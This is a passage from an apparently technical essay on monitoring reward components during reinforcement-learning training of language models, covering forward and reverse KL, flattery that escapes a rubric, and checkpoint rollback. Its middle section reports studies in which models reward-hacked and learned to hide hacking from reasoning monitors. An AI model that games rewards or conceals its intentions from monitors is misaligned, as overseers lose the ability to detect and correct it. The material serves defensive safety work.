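The gap also has a serious limitation. It measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect when the rubric omits something important. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Δ kept moving towards zero until the end, but judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model on most prompts, as described earlier.

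Developers could adapt the method to one neglected component, for example by putting only the rule against flattery in the assistant's system prompt. If Δ moved away from zero after the cut, the assistant's normal responses would be drifting away from those it writes when told not to flatter. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whole rubrics, so how well this works for a single rule is unknown.

### Behaviour that the starting model almost never showed

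Component scores cover only what somebody thought to measure. The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model can show that something new has appeared without specifying what. It comes in two directions, which behave very differently. If π₀ is the starting model and π_T the trained policy,

- forward KL averages log(π₀/π_T) over responses from the starting model, and
- reverse KL averages log(π_T/π₀) over responses from the trained policy.

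Suppose the starting model used a particular form of flattery once in a million responses, and the policy learns to use it in 5% of them. The forward KL is about −ln 0.95 = 0.05, because it is averaged over the starting model's responses, which almost never include this flattery and have mostly just become 5% less likely. The reverse KL is 0.05 × ln(50,000) + 0.95 × ln 0.95, or about 0.49. If the flattery had been a thousand times rarer at the start, the reverse KL would be 0.84 and the forward KL would still be 0.05.

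Li and colleagues prove that if a policy keeps a share 1 − ε of its old behaviour and devotes the remaining ε to something new, the forward KL can't exceed −ln(1 − ε), however strange the new behaviour is. The reverse KL has no such limit. They illustrate this using normal distributions, with the new behaviour as a second peak six standard deviations from the first.

| Change | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
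| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of responses move to a new peak | 0.0505 | 0.704 |
| All responses shift by one standard deviation | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| Both changes at once | 0.528 | 1.161 |
| The policy abandons one of two original peaks | 8.31 | 0.689 |

The second row represents ordinary drift, which raises both measures equally. With this drift present, the new peak adds 11% to the forward KL but 143% to the reverse KL. The difference between the two measures is 0.65 without the drift and 0.63 with it, so it may be a better sign of a new peak than either measure alone. However, the difference can also change when a policy's responses become more or less varied, even if no new kind of response appears.

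The last row shows why it is useful to track both forward and reverse KL. If the assistant stopped giving critical feedback, the forward KL would rise much more than the reverse KL. Li and colleagues describe forward KL as a monitor for forgetting and reverse KL as a monitor for invention.

Li and colleagues found the same contrast in a language model, in the short single-reward runs they used to choose an anchor. Training Qwen3-1.7B on brevity alone and on correctness alone gave the same forward KL per token, 0.16, but the reverse KL was 3.47 for brevity and 0.29 for correctness. They didn't test the measures as alarms during training on a combined reward.

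When the reverse KL is high, the developers can look for the new behaviour by sorting the policy's responses by their log-ratio per token and reading the top few dozen, which are the ones the starting model would have been least likely to write. The new behaviour isn't necessarily bad, since useful reasoning may also have been rare in the starting model's responses.

### How monitors fail

Training may produce behaviour that is new to the scorer. The edit test suggested that the flattery rule catches open praise but misses a comparison to Chekhov. Suppose the rule catches 90% of the assistant's flattery at first, but only 30% after the assistant shifts towards comparisons and quieter compliments. If the true rate of flattery triples from 1% to 3%, the measured rate stays at 0.9%.

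A small weight encourages this shift. On the short story, with the rule at 0.1, the measured response earns 0.76, open praise earns 0.84 and the comparison to Chekhov earns 0.94. The rule's weight is too small to prevent flattery, but it still adds 0.1 to the reward for flattery the rule can't detect. At zero weight, both kinds of flattery would earn the same, and training would not favor the hidden kind. A component with a small positive weight may therefore give too little protection to be useful as a reward while becoming less reliable as a monitor. Developers who intend to cut a weight almost to zero may do better to cut it to zero and keep the component only as a monitor.

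The defence is to keep testing the scorer throughout the run by having people read responses it passed as well as those it flagged. Finding no flattery in 300 passed responses would suggest that at most about 1% of passed responses contain it.

A monitor can also make the same errors as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal importance to recognizing passes and failures. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B, one of the training judges, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The panel was therefore hardly more accurate than the judge it was checking, and shared mistakes could explain part of GPT-OSS-120B's low exploitation rate. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The comparison itself is imperfect, since human graders disagree with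 each other about as often as the judges disagree with them, and the responses came from older models.

A monitor stops working if training starts to optimize against it. This matters for models that reason in writing before they answer, because that reasoning is particularly useful to monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read the reasoning of another as it worked on coding tasks, and found that this can catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi argues against ever penalizing a model for mentioning a hack in its reasoning, because the model would learn to hide its intentions and the developers would lose their means of detecting them.

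Google analysed a small existing training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects a model's reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; passage reproduced in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

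A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement, even though the model was probably cheating more. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number that the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

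A controller that raises a component's weight whenever its score falls turns that component back into a training target. Choosing a checkpoint by a judge's score also puts slight optimization pressure on that score. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the judge's average score has a standard error of 0.01, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.019 better than it is, on average. Developers should rescore the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts and keep at least one judge out of both training and selection.

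### Working out what a fall means

When the score of a component with little or no weight falls, the developers have to decide whether the cause is noise, an intended trade-off or exploitation. They should write down in advance how far they are willing to let the score fall and what they expect in return. Otherwise it is tempting to describe any fall as necessary for progress. OpenAI had a comparable warning before the GPT-4o update, when expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nothing required the company to stop the release.

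| Check | Noise | Intended trade | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score fresh responses from the same checkpoint | The fall disappears | The fall remains | The fall remains |
| Compare old and new responses blind, on prompts where the component fell | No clear preference | Judges like the new responses at least as much | Judges prefer the old responses |
| Look for gains outside the reward | None that last | The gains that the developers wanted | Few or none, although the combined reward is higher |

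Scoring fresh responses rules out only sampling noise. Two training runs with identical settings can also finish with different scores, so the fall in the component's score should be larger than the differences between repeated runs, or at least larger than the fluctuations in the run that kept the old weights. If the score falls just as much in that run, cutting the weight didn't cause the fall.

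The blind comparison should concentrate on prompts where the component's score fell, because other prompts would dilute the result. Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split takes about 260 pairs at a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power. For the assistant, the judges must read the stories, or the flattery may mislead them too.

Suppose a checkpoint has 20 flattering responses out of 1,200, when the old rate would predict 6, and a fresh sample has 18. Noise is very unlikely to explain both counts. Readers check all 38 responses and judge the praise undeserved in 27 of them, or 71%. Most of the flattery is therefore exploitation, but some is warmth that the developers wanted. The developers can also use the 71% to estimate how much weight the rule needs. In the earlier batch, flattery added 0.30 to the combined reward through approval. If 71% of that was undeserved, a weight of about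 0.21 would cancel the error. With only 38 responses, the plausible range is about 0.17 to 0.26.

A separate check on whether praise is deserved would fit this result better than any single weight, because a weight of 0.21 also discourages the other 29%. But the developers can change the weight more quickly, and they can use it while they build the check.

### Restoring the weight or going back

Restoring the weight and continuing training from the current checkpoint preserves whatever else the policy has learned, but this works only if the policy still produces the old behaviour often enough. In Li and colleagues' model, the expected change in a behaviour's logit (its score in the policy) is proportional to how often the policy samples that behaviour. The table applies their formula to a policy that gives either measured or flattering responses, after the restored weight has given measured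 responses the higher reward. Each group has eight responses.

| Share of measured responses | Groups containing both kinds | Push towards measured responses, relative to the first row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 45% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

When 1% of responses are measured in tone and the rest are flattering, more than 92% of groups contain only flattery, so the policy can't learn the difference from them. The idealized update behind the covariance law doesn't capture the resulting slowdown in learning.

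The runs with a floor under the second reward come closest to testing a late correction. The Qwen models didn't recover in those runs, even after the second reward's weight had fallen to zero. The assistant might recover more readily, because a measured opinion is easy to write and the right answer in those runs was also hard to find.

A reasonable policy is to restore the weight and continue training from the current checkpoint if the old behaviour still appears in at least about 10% of responses to the affected prompts, and to return to an earlier checkpoint if it is rarer. The 10% threshold is a judgment based on the table. Developers can instead run a trial of 50 updates at the restored weight, and should return to an earlier checkpoint if the component's score doesn't visibly improve.

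Developers should return to a checkpoint from before the decline, which may be well before the first alarm. In the two-response example with a step size of 1, flattery grows from 1% to 7% after 25 updates, 36% after 50 and 80% after 75. With a checkpoint every 25 updates, ignoring two alarms can turn a policy that needs a small correction into one that has largely stopped giving measured feedback. The average advantage of flattering responses would already have been positive at the start, so tracking it can help developers locate the last checkpoint at which training still discouraged those responses.

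Returning to an earlier checkpoint without changing the reward will probably produce the same result, as it did for the search agent that collapsed a second time after its developer changed only the length limit. Before resuming, the developers need to raise the component's weight above its critical value, reduce the weight on approval, or add a gate. If no clean checkpoint remains, they can fine-tune the policy on responses saved before the cut until measured feedback is common enough for reinforcement learning to work with.
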